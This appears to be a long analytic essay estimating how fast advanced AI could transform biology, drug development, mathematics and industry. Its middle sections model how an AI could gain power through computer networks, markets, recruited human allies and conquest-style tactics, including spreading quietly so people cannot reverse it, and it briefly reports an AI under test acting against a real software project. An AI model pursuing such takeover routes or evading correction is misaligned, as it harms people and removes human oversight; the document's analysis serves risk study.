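Amodei assumes millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many of these discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

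He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The two views are compatible because a three-year series of experiments still takes three years, whether AIs run one such series or a thousand side by side. Extra intelligence can greatly increase the number of results, but the first still takes three years to arrive.

If thinking 100 times as fast sped up biology tenfold, then by Amdahl's law only about 9 percent of the time spent on biology research would be waiting. That seems low for a field in which animal experiments take months and human ones take years. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on AIs running many projects at once and finding ways to use fewer or shorter experiments. He expects the gains from fewer or shorter experiments to grow over time, for example if AIs develop tests on cells that replace tests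 on live animals.

Even sceptics admit that some progress needs no new experiments. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argues that missing data and slow construction will prevent an explosion of progress, but it expects AI to find a great deal in papers that nobody has time to read, such as signs that a drug which failed against one disease might work against another. Doctors would still have to test the drug on patients.

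### Shorter waits and fewer rounds

Replies to Kelly fall into two groups, which a second formula separates. Suppose a project has n rounds that must follow one another, and each round needs h days of thinking at human speed and w days of waiting. The project takes

T = n × (h/s + w).

Faster thinking reduces only h/s, the thinking time per round. Quicker tests reduce w, the wait per round, while learning more from each test or doing without some tests reduces n, the number of rounds. A project with 20 rounds, each with nine days of thinking and one of waiting, takes people 200 days. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast needs 26. If the AI also halves the wait, the project takes 16 days. If it halves the number of rounds instead, the project takes 13.

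Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's replies describe ways an AI could need fewer rounds of experiments. It might notice that old observations already contain the answer. It might measure many things in one complicated experiment and do the hard work of untangling the results. Or it might skip the test by designing a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They give the example of GPS satellites, which engineers fitted with two clock programs, one that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

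Simulation also reduces the number of rounds of real experiments. Engineers can sometimes train a robot's controller entirely in simulation because they know the relevant physics well. Where they don't, Kelly's point holds, and they have to use the first rounds to check whether the simulation is right. After that, an AI can test thousands of simulated designs and build only the best.

Parallel tests also save time by reducing the number of rounds, rather than by shortening each one. *Think Twice*, a 2013 reply to Kelly, cites a machine that tests 1,536 chemical samples at once. Suppose the right dose is one of a million possible settings, and each test shows whether it lies higher or lower. Testing one setting at a time halves the range each round and takes 20 rounds, while testing 1,536 at a time cuts it about 1,500-fold each round and takes two. If the cells need a week to respond, the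 search shrinks from 20 weeks to two, but no number of machines can bring it below one week.

Only a few of the replies shorten the wait itself. A better instrument may detect in a day an effect that used to take a month to show, and a miniature version of an experiment may finish sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest engineering a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that an AI need not wait for people to carry them out. An AI could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 70 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority verdict of 25 tests is right about 98 percent of the time. But when a drug behaves differently in a dish than in a liver, the errors are not independent, and all 25 dishes may give the same wrong answer.

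History gives mixed evidence on how much time all this would save. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods, and which mapped most of the genome in its last two years. But it still took 13 years. They also cite general relativity, which astronomers first tested on new data at the eclipse of May 1919, three and a half years after Einstein completed it. Before then, though, careful physicists could already see that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Relativity is a favourable case because one compact theory accounts for many observations. Biology has few theories of that kind, and the details of a cell's chemistry are largely accidents of evolution that someone has to look up or measure.

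### From proofs to automated laboratories

Mathematics involves almost no waiting, because a computer can check a formal proof. If a mathematician works on a proof for a year and a program checks it in an hour, waiting makes up about one part in 2,000 of the total, so Amdahl's limit is far above any plausible serial speed. Software is similar when automatic tests cover what the program has to do. Programmers can release something that half works and repair it the same day, whereas the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right. Software still involves long waits when the only real test of a program is how customers use it over several months, or when each test requires training a new AI model.

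Laboratory biology comes next, with waits of hours to weeks. The first step in the scenario Kelly ridiculed, in which an AI designs a protein and a laboratory makes it, has now happened. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, general-purpose models designed small proteins to attach to five chosen targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. A partner company made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The specialised model RFdiffusion had a 19 percent success rate in its original paper, on a partly different set of targets. Redesigning parts of existing antibodies worked more often. In one test, 128 of 182 new sequences attached to the target, and in another,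 179 of 272 did.

Hit rates for individual targets varied widely around the average. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly, the hit rates ranged from about 28 percent to 1.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need to test about seven designs at the higher rate and about 150 at the lower one. It could test either number in a single batch, so for an easy target, raising the hit rate further saves more money than time. A higher hit rate does save time when a protein needs several properties at once, because one that attaches to its target may still be unstable, ineffective or toxic, and any of these failures can require another round of design.

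Other groups are automating the whole loop. In October 2026 Google described an AI agent that designs molecules, has a liquid-handling robot test them, reads the results and revises its plan. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that in one experiment the agent seemed to have found a better molecule, until a control showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent's reasoning before the experiment had not caught the error. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Scientists still check the sequences and supervise the robot, and Google calls the system a research prototype.

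Robots mainly remove the waits caused by manual work and limited working hours. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) describes how they are taking over the slowest manual tasks at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Some laboratories now run around the clock, although people still have to repair the robots (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). A machine that works 168 hours a week can do about four times as much handling as a person who works 40. But if preparing samples takes eight hours and the cells then need 72 hours to grow, even instant preparation only cuts the cycle from 80 hours to 72.

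Drug design at the company Insilico Medicine is a complete design cycle whose speed has been measured. The company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for further development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry, according to Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives a range of 12 to 18 months and adds that its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules per project. The stage of drug development that depends most on thought is therefore roughly two to four times as fast at Insilico as in the industry.

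### A drug from discovery to approval

One of Insilico's drugs, rentosertib, shows how much of that gain remains at the end. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. AI chose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and designed the molecule that blocks it. Like other drugs, rentosertib must then pass three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger group.

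The table compares the actual and planned durations for rentosertib with typical ones. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the typical trial and review times for 2011–2020. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) gives the length of rentosertib's discovery stage, and *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the drug's planned dates.

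| Stage | Typical drug | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory tests, up to a chosen molecule | 2.5–4 years | about 1.5 years |
| Further safety tests, Phase 1 and Phase 2 | 5.9 years for the two phases alone | about 5.25 years |
| Phase 3, up to first results | 3.3 years | 3.25 years (planned) |
| Application and review | 1.3 years | 0.75 years (planned) |
| Total | 13–14.5 years, plus further safety tests | 10.75 years |

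Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. If AI had finished the discovery stage in one day, the drug would arrive 18 months sooner, making the whole project only 1.16 times as fast. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

There were several kinds of delay in the middle years. The Phase 2 trial in China began enrolling in June 2023 and its last patient finished in August 2024, even though each of the 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks. Another 25 months passed before the first Phase 3 patient was dosed, in September 2026. Insilico had a similar trial under way in the United States, but planning and decisions, which AI could speed up, presumably took some of the time. Gaps between trials added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024,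 according to the health data company IQVIA (2025).

Phase 3 is easier to take apart. Insilico's plan allows four years from the first dose to approval:

- 26 months to enrol 320 patients
- 12 months until the last of them completes a year of treatment
- 1 month to the first results
- 3 months to prepare the application
- 6 months for the regulator's review

If thinking at the company took no time, that would save at most the four months of analysis and writing. If the regulator's six-month review also took no time, the total would fall from 48 months to 38, making the process about 1.3 times faster. Six months is already quick for a review. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found a median of 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

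Enrolment is the longest step, and it depends more on hospitals than on biology. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each would recruit roughly one patient every four months. Doubling the number of sites might halve the 26 months of enrolment if the new sites recruited as well as the old ones, but it would require more money and doctors.

Industry figures show no general acceleration yet. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the time from the start of Phase 1 to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, while average enrolment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. AI has helped companies choose better candidates, however. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) puts the Phase 1 success rate of AI-assisted drugs from small companies at 75 percent, well above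 that of comparable drugs, with no drop in Phase 2 success. The sample is small, but if the advantage lasts, companies will need fewer attempts for each approved drug, even though each attempt takes as long as before.

An AI could save much more time by designing a drug that works much better. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because they have to measure small or doubtful benefits. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. At the planned rate of recruitment, enrolling 80 patients would take six and a half months instead of the 26 months now planned, and the time from first dose to approval would fall from four years to less than two and a half. Regulators might still want more patients to detect rare side effects. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which were approved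 in nine months and, he thinks, arguably should have been approved in two. But infections were so common that the vaccines' benefit showed up quickly, whereas lung scarring develops over years.

The year of treatment would then be the longest wait left. In Phase 2, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Changes in certain blood proteins correlated with changes in lung capacity. If such a protein reliably predicted patients' condition after a year, a 12-week trial could replace a 52-week one and save another nine months. But before regulators could rely on it, someone would have to follow patients for the full year to confirm the prediction.

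## Estimating change through existing computers, markets and people

An AI could act through the billions of computers, the financial markets and the few billion workers that already exist, without building anything first. How quickly it could change the world this way depends on how long it takes to get access, how long the effect takes to spread, and how long people take to reverse it. The famous speed records usually cover only the time an effect took to spread.

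### Computer networks

The standard example of fast spread is Slammer, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). It began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. After about three minutes the worm was probing 55 million addresses a second, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

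The doubling time is based on an estimate that each infected machine infected about seven others a minute, or one about every 8.5 seconds. Continuous growth at that rate would double the number every six seconds, but the difference hardly matters. Growing from one machine to 75,000, the minimum number infected, takes 16.2 doublings, or 2.3 minutes at 8.5 seconds each. The real worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the network and more and more of its probes reached machines it had already infected.

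Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to contact each target and wait for a reply before sending itself, and its numbers doubled every 37 minutes. Slammer's whole program fitted into one small packet that needed no reply, so only the capacity of the connection limited its spread, and its doubling time was about 260 times shorter.

Many networks began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. The worm carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

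A software update can spread without a break-in because its recipients have already agreed to accept it. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a defective update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

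The repair took far longer, because staff often had to restart crashed machines by hand. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to Texas Public Radio's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the affected software was back online by the evening of 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. Recovery to that level took up to 200 times as long as the spread. Airlines that did not use CrowdStrike, such as Southwest and Alaska, cancelled relatively few flights, according to Fortune (2024). An update can reach only a company's existing customers, and CrowdStrike had taken years to build its customer base.

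Neither event gave anyone lasting control of the machines. Slammer produced so much traffic that network operators could recognise and block it at once, and a crashed computer is no use to an attacker. To keep control, an AI would have to spread quietly. Moore and colleagues warn that a worm that stopped probing after ten minutes could have lain dormant on 75,000 machines. Investigators would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected computers. In July 2026 an AI system under test acted against a real software project, so AI misuse of network access is no longer only theoretical.

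### Financial markets

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the staffs of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more.

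The futures fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not start the fall but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. By 2:45 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the futures rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

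The futures recovered in less than twice the time they took to fall, whereas the CrowdStrike repair took about 200 times as long as the spread. A price is only a record of what people and programs will pay, so it can recover as soon as buyers return, but a technician may have to visit a crashed server to fix it. For any disruption, it is useful to ask whether the repair can be delivered the same way the damage spread.

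Some of the losses disappeared because people decided to cancel the trades. More than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 percent away from their level a few minutes earlier. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel trades beyond that threshold, in 286 securities according to the SEC. An investor who sold at half the earlier price did not have the sale cancelled. Explaining the crash took much longer than ending it. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the main findings to 30 September, almost five months later.

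An AI could move prices within minutes, but it would keep its profits only if exchanges, banks and courts honoured the trades. Earning money steadily from useful work would be slower, but those earnings would be much harder to cancel.

### Work that a computer can check

In 2026, teams of AI agents also finished digital jobs that mathematicians had expected to take years. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of copies of its model Claude rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They finished in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

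The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or an average of 6,300 a second. About 126 copies working around the clock would produce that much at 50 tokens a second, the example rate used earlier. That is a small workforce for a large AI company, so its size does not explain the result.

Earlier attempts with the same kind of agents failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build it, the platform arranges mathematical statements in a single tree, linked by proofs. An agent could prove a theorem near the top from statements further down while other agents were still proving those statements. Lean then accepted or rejected each proof.

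Automatic checking saved time. When Wiles first announced a proof, in 1993, experts spent two months checking it before one of them asked the question that exposed a serious gap. Lean checks proofs without an expert reader, so dozens of agents could build on each other's results without trusting each other. A mistaken proof wasted some computing time but could not spoil the work that depended on it. Lean cannot judge whether a statement is worth proving. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

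The agents were poor judges of their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major step would take one to three weeks. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a larger project of the same kind. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its proof took about 100 mathematicians and some 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that produced a checked version in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, which they had to replace with a different one.

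A project led from Tsinghua University achieved much less with a different set-up. 韩扬眉 (2026) reports that its AI system took about seven months to formalise four theorems on the way to the same classification. That was still fast by human standards, since one of the four had previously taken 15 people six years. The project's longest chain of theorems, each depending on the one before, had 458 levels, and running independent tasks in parallel made the work only 4.2 times faster than doing them in turn.

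All these jobs started from proofs that people had already found. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result is better evidence of how fast large teams can work when the goal is exact and a machine can check whether they have met it. Some commercial software meets those conditions, and so does the search for security flaws, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Six months passed between the discovery of Slammer's flaw and the worm's release, and AI may shorten that stage more than any other part of a network attack. There is no comparable test for running a company or negotiating a treaty, so 11 days is a bad guide to how long those would take.

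### Directing human labour

An AI without robots could still direct people. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones while an AI gives each of them moment-to-moment advice. The AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. They assume that workers become twice as productive, organisations become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they report as about 10. They call the work a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of the gains.

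The estimated gain from better workers comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so a twofold gain requires the average worker to match the very best. An AI speaking through an earpiece could pass on what those workers know, such as the order in which they do things or the faults they look for, but not their strength or dexterity. On an assembly line, the speed of the belt also limits everyone. Davidson and Hadshar reply that AI might push people beyond today's best, which is possible where poor instructions are what limits them.

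Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Better management may be one reason, but they may also have newer machines, better staff or products that sell at higher prices. An AI's advice would not give other firms newer machines, and counting better staff again would duplicate the first gain. Still, an AI could spread knowledge of good organisation to thousands of firms at once, so this is probably where it would help most.

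Doubling the manual workforce is the least certain step. Office workers would have to lose their jobs or be able to earn more from manual work, and they would then need training, tools and perhaps a move. Economists often assume that, with a fixed stock of machines, output grows roughly as the quantity of labour to the power 0.6. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times the labour, which would raise output only 2.3-fold. With the threefold gain from organisation, output would rise about 7-fold instead of 12-fold. Running factories at night would recover some of the difference, since many machines stand idle then.

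The table sets Forethought's values beside a more cautious set, chosen to show how quickly the product shrinks.

| Source of gain | Forethought | Cautious | Assumption behind the cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.25 | AI closes half the gap to workers 1.5 times as productive |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.7 | Advice transfers a gain that firms would need to make twice to match the best |
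| More manual workers | 2 | 1.2 | Manual work expands by a fifth |
| Combined | 12 | 2.6 | |

Even the cautious total, a 2.6-fold rise, would mean growth of about 38 percent a year if spread over three years, and a tenfold rise would mean 115 percent. Over ten years, the figures are 10 and 26 percent. The phones already exist, so the pace would depend mostly on whether employers and workers accept the arrangement, and on the supply of materials and energy. In either case, the gain happens only once. When people are working about as well as they can, further growth has to come from more machines, including the fully automated factories that Davidson and Hadshar expect to follow.

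### Political control before industrial change

Governing people is another way to direct their labour. Kokotajlo, who would measure takeoff by the point of no return, argues that a small group with moderate advantages can sometimes take control of a large society before its economy changes much. He bases this on three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

Kokotajlo infers from three conquests that an AI might not need overwhelming technology or a large share of the world's resources to gain power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men and entered the Inca capital, Cusco, a year later. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 for Portugal with forces of one or two thousand, gaining a hold on Indian Ocean trade. All three had better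 ships and weapons than their opponents, and experience in setting local rivals against each other, but none had an industrial economy behind him.

Disease is the most serious objection. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor, and an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father and helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. When readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo conceded that the lesson may hold only in times of chaos. The objection applies less to Albuquerque's conquests, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long shared diseases with Europe. But he mostly seized ports, which is much less than ruling the societies inland.

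The small numbers are also misleading. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, and both Spaniards received reinforcements from overseas. But the allies support the argument as much as they weaken it, because Cortés gained an army by negotiation rather than raising one at home. An AI able to win over a faction, a company or part of an army could do the same.

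Selection bias is a harder objection to answer, because these conquests are famous for having succeeded. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Spanish expedition to Florida in 1528 lost nearly all its men. We can't estimate the odds of the next attempt from three successes. Taking the capital also didn't end Inca resistance in Peru, where an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

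The cases show that control can change hands within a year or two through existing weapons, workers and quarrels, but not that it could happen in days. Cortés needed months to find allies and march inland, and he had to besiege the capital after its people drove him out. An AI could negotiate with thousands of potential allies at once, but those people would still take time to decide, and some would warn others. Modern governments also know far more about AI than Atahualpa knew about Spain.

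### What the AI would still need from people

An AI would still depend on human work. Its computers need constant electricity, and a data centre's backup generators usually hold fuel for a few days at most. People run the power stations, repair the lines and deliver the fuel. Chips, disks and cooling pumps also wear out, though more slowly. If a fifth of a data centre's working machines failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about three years. Replacements come from factories that depend on thousands of suppliers, so an AI that crippled the economy would also cut off its own supply of spare parts.

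How much power this gives people depends on whether they can act on it. Delta's staff could restart their servers because they knew which ones had failed and nobody tried to stop them. A power company can cut off a data centre, but only if its managers know what is running there and are willing to lose everything else that depends on it. The Spanish in Mexico relied on conquered people to grow their food, yet ruled for three centuries. An AI in that position would need enough engineers and electricians to keep working, whether for pay, out of fear or because they didn't know who they were working for.

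## Estimating how fast machines could build more machines with known methods

Once people are working as well as AI can direct them to, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion, in which production accelerates because automated factories build more automated factories. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but people did much of the building. The estimates below assume that AI controls robots as well as people control their own bodies, and that factories otherwise use methods engineers already know.

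### Dividing capital by what it produces

The quickest estimate compares what a factory is worth with what it makes. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys in. Davidson and Hadshar apply this ratio to the whole of US manufacturing, which in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value:

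5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years.

Their page prints both amounts in billions, but only trillions make sense. The error doesn't affect the ratio. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series by Damon Binder of the foundation Coefficient Giving, uses data from the same agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion, and a fifth of that would be $5.4 trillion.

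The 2.1 years is a payback time, meaning how long the original stock of machines takes to produce output equal to itself. The stock doubles sooner than that because new machines start making further machines before the payback time is over. If a year's output is 0.48 of the stock and all of it goes straight back into production, the stock doubles in 0.69 / 0.48, or 1.4 years. If 8 percent of the stock wears out each year, growth falls to 0.40 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

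Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their two-year estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build and because the ratio ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. They also shorten it because robots would probably cost less than the workers they replace and could run the factory day and night. If AI also managed the equipment much better than people do, the equipment might produce two to four times as much. Their final estimate is a doubling in about a year or less.

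The ratio's main weakness is that it covers the wrong set of industries, and none of these adjustments fixes that. US manufacturing includes bakeries and drug plants, which can't make machines, but excludes the mines, roads and power stations that every factory depends on. A power station needs far more capital per dollar of output than most factories do.

### How soon a robot repays its cost

Davidson and Hadshar's other calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its production cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night works three times as many hours, and if AI controls it as skilfully as the best workers control their own bodies, it does twice as much per hour. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, so Davidson and Hadshar assume $100,000, which the robot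 would earn back in five months.

Binder estimates six weeks. He values the robot's work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, or about $260,000, which is about a tenth more than Davidson and Hadshar's figure. Almost all of the gap between the two estimates comes from the cost of the robot, which he puts at $30,000, 3.3 times less than they do.

The $30,000 is a guess at the cost of a mass-produced humanoid. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars if manufacturers make about as many of them as cars, because the two use much the same parts. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder's six-week estimate also assumes that the robot spends almost no time under repair, and a robot that spent half its time in the workshop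 would need twelve weeks.

The world's robots might take longer than six weeks to double even if each one repays its price in that time, because the price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owner spreads that cost over many years of production. If robots doubled every year, they would have to build as much new factory space each year as already existed. An owner who had been spreading the cost over ten years would have to recover it in one, making that part of the price ten times higher. If robots doubled every two years, that part would be five times higher. A robot earns $480,000 in two years, which would nearly cover a fivefold rise in its entire price.

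Factories now take a year or two to build. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, which would cost more and may not be possible. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate from five months to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, assuming that half of a robot's cost today pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free. They trust this method less than the one based on the ratio of capital to output.

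Its other weakness is the assumed wage. A robot could earn $30 an hour while workers were scarce, but a billion robots would have to share the same machines and materials, so each would earn less. The payback time would lengthen until a robot was no better an investment than a lathe or a power station. An estimate for the whole economy also has to include that other equipment.

### Counting what every industry needs

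In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to make such estimates, called input-output analysis, which records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to work out how fast industry could switch to making arms.

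The US government still compiles these tables, and Binder uses the 2017 set, which covers about 400 industries. He combines it with tables of each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. From these he computes the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

An economy with only two products, machinery and electricity, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it needs no human labour, and that:

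- making $1 of machinery uses up 20 cents of electricity
- making $1 of machinery a year takes $1 of installed machines, and making $1 of electricity a year takes $3
- 5 percent of installed machines wear out each year

To make $100 of machinery a year, this economy needs $20 of electricity. It therefore needs 100 + (3 × 20) = $160 of installed machines. Replacing worn-out machines takes $8 of the new machinery, which leaves $92 to add to the stock:

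growth rate = 92 / 160 = 0.575 a year.

At that rate, the economy doubles every 1.2 years. It would grow more slowly with any other mix of the two products. If it had enough power stations to make $30 of electricity instead of $20, it would have another $30 of machines that wore out without producing anything useful, and growth would fall to 0.48.

For hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes an equation between tables of numbers:

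(I − A − D)x = λBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, table A gives the inputs it uses up, D gives what it needs to replace worn-out capital, and B gives the capital it must have installed. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after industries have used some as inputs and some to replace worn-out capital. The right side is what the economy needs to grow at the rate λ. For machinery in the example, the equation is 100 − 8 = λ × 160.

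A value of λ for which this equation has a solution is called an eigenvalue, and the largest is the von Neumann growth rate. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a corresponding mix of outputs in which every industry produces a positive amount. A computer finds the rate and the mix together.

A single sector that needs a lot of capital can slow the whole economy's growth. In the example, electricity makes up only a sixth of output, but if power stations needed $6 of machines per dollar of electricity instead of $3, growth would fall from 0.575 to 0.40 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

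### The rates Binder finds

Binder starts with an economy where labour is free and then adds costs one at a time. The table gives annual growth rates when plants keep their present hours and when they run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency.

| Costs included so far | Present hours | Emergency hours | Doubling time at emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|
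| Equipment and materials only | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If every plant ran nonstop, 168 hours a week, the rate with delays would be 0.95, a doubling in about nine months. Binder expects robots to work somewhere between emergency hours and this schedule.

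His later essay summarises the results as a doubling roughly every year, well under two years with construction delays, and 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output. The 20-month figure is somewhat optimistic. Halving reinvestment halves the growth rate, so the figure implies a doubling every ten months when everything is reinvested. With the delays in the table, a doubling at full reinvestment takes 1.2 years at emergency hours. For an economy that consumes about half of what it makes, the 2.2 years in the last row is the better figure.

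The essay also suggests that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't affect growth much. But in Part 1 of the series, the same increase cuts the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half.

Estimates for other rich countries are similar. Using coarser tables and assuming free labour, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He sets aside Ireland, where profits shifted in by multinational companies inflate measured output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look unreliable. The comparison does not include China, the largest manufacturer.

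### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

A half-finished factory ties up machines and materials that could have been making more machines elsewhere, and the faster the economy grows, the more that costs. Suppose each dollar of working capital makes k dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes τ years to start work. The growth rate r then satisfies

r = k × e^(−rτ).

With k = 1 and no delay, the rate r is 1. A six-month delay cuts r to 0.70. If each machine then makes twice as much (k = 2), r rises only to 1.13, because the delay stays the same.

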